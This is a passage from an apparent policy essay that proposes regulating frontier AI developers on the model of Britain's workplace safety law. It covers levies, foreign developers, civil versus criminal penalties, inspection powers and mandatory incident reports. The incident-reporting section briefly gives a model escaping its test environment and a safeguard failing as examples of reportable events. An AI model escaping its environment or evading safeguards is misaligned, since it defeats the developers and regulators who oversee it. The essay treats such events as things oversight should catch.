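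Money alone won't keep a regulator strong. *HSE under pressure*, a report by the inspectors' union Prospect, attributes HSE's shrinking staff to budget cuts since 2010 and years of low pay rises. Prospect has an interest in saying so, but the fall in inspections is consistent with its account. A levy that governments could not divert would protect an AI regulator better than an annual grant.

### Developers in other countries

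Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and British and Australian inspectors have no power to enter a laboratory in San Francisco. In one of the first disputes under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 in October 2025 for not answering its requests for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American federal court, arguing that a British regulator had no authority over it, and its lawyers said it would not pay.

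A developer that sells to British banks and hospitals has a great deal to lose in Britain, unlike a company such as 4chan, and usually has a London office. The Online Safety Act lets Ofcom ask a court to order payment firms, advertisers and internet providers to stop dealing with a service that won't comply. An AI law could include the same power for hosted models. It could also copy the EU AI Act, which requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact.

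If developers ignore all this, the regulator could use the importer rule in section 6 to hold the local firm responsible. That rule would not cover open-weight models that people download themselves. For those, the best available answer is for governments to agree on common standards before release.

### Criminal or civil penalties

Breach of the British workplace duty is a crime. Criminal law gets directors' attention, particularly since Parliament made prison available for most of these offences in 2008. But criminal penalties, especially prison, make the reversed burden of proof in section 40 harder to defend. The Court of Appeal upheld section 40 in *R v Davies* in 2002 partly because the defendant did not risk prison. An AI law that made developers prove their innocence and allowed their staff to be imprisoned would invite a challenge under human rights law.

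Civil penalties would mostly avoid the problem. The regulator could fine a company without a criminal trial, and the company would still have to prove that it had done what was reasonably practicable. The fines would have to be far larger than the British average of £140,000, which a frontier developer might spend on computing in minutes. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Lawmakers could then reserve criminal charges for plainly dishonest or defiant conduct, such as destroying test records, lying to an inspector or releasing a model after the regulator has prohibited it.

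### Work that leaves few traces

An inspector can see that a bakery's mixer has no guard, but nobody can see a safety test that an AI developer decided not to run. AI developers are easier to inspect than builders in one way, because computers can record every step that an agent takes. But the developer decides what to record, how long to keep it and, as METR's review of Anthropic showed, how much of it the public sees.

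The law can require the records and treat a gap in them as evidence against the developer, as the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would. Inspectors would need powers like HSE's to enter premises without an appointment, copy documents and require people to answer questions. Under the 1974 Act, answers that people are compelled to give can't be used against them in court, which makes it safer for an engineer to be frank. Protecting employees who report concerns would help for the same reason.

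Britain's workplace regulations also require firms to report certain dangerous occurrences even if nobody is hurt. Spence notes that in industries where disasters are rare, regulators need data on the events that come before them, such as gas leaks on oil platforms. For AI, the equivalents would include a model escaping its test environment or a safeguard failing for several hours. The outage at OpenAI in early July 2026 would probably have counted.

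The usefulness of such reports depends on firms' willingness to make them. Spence found that employers fail to report many non-fatal injuries, and developers would be tempted to do the same. Besides going easier on firms that report themselves, the regulator would need to check samples of developers' logs to find firms that don't.
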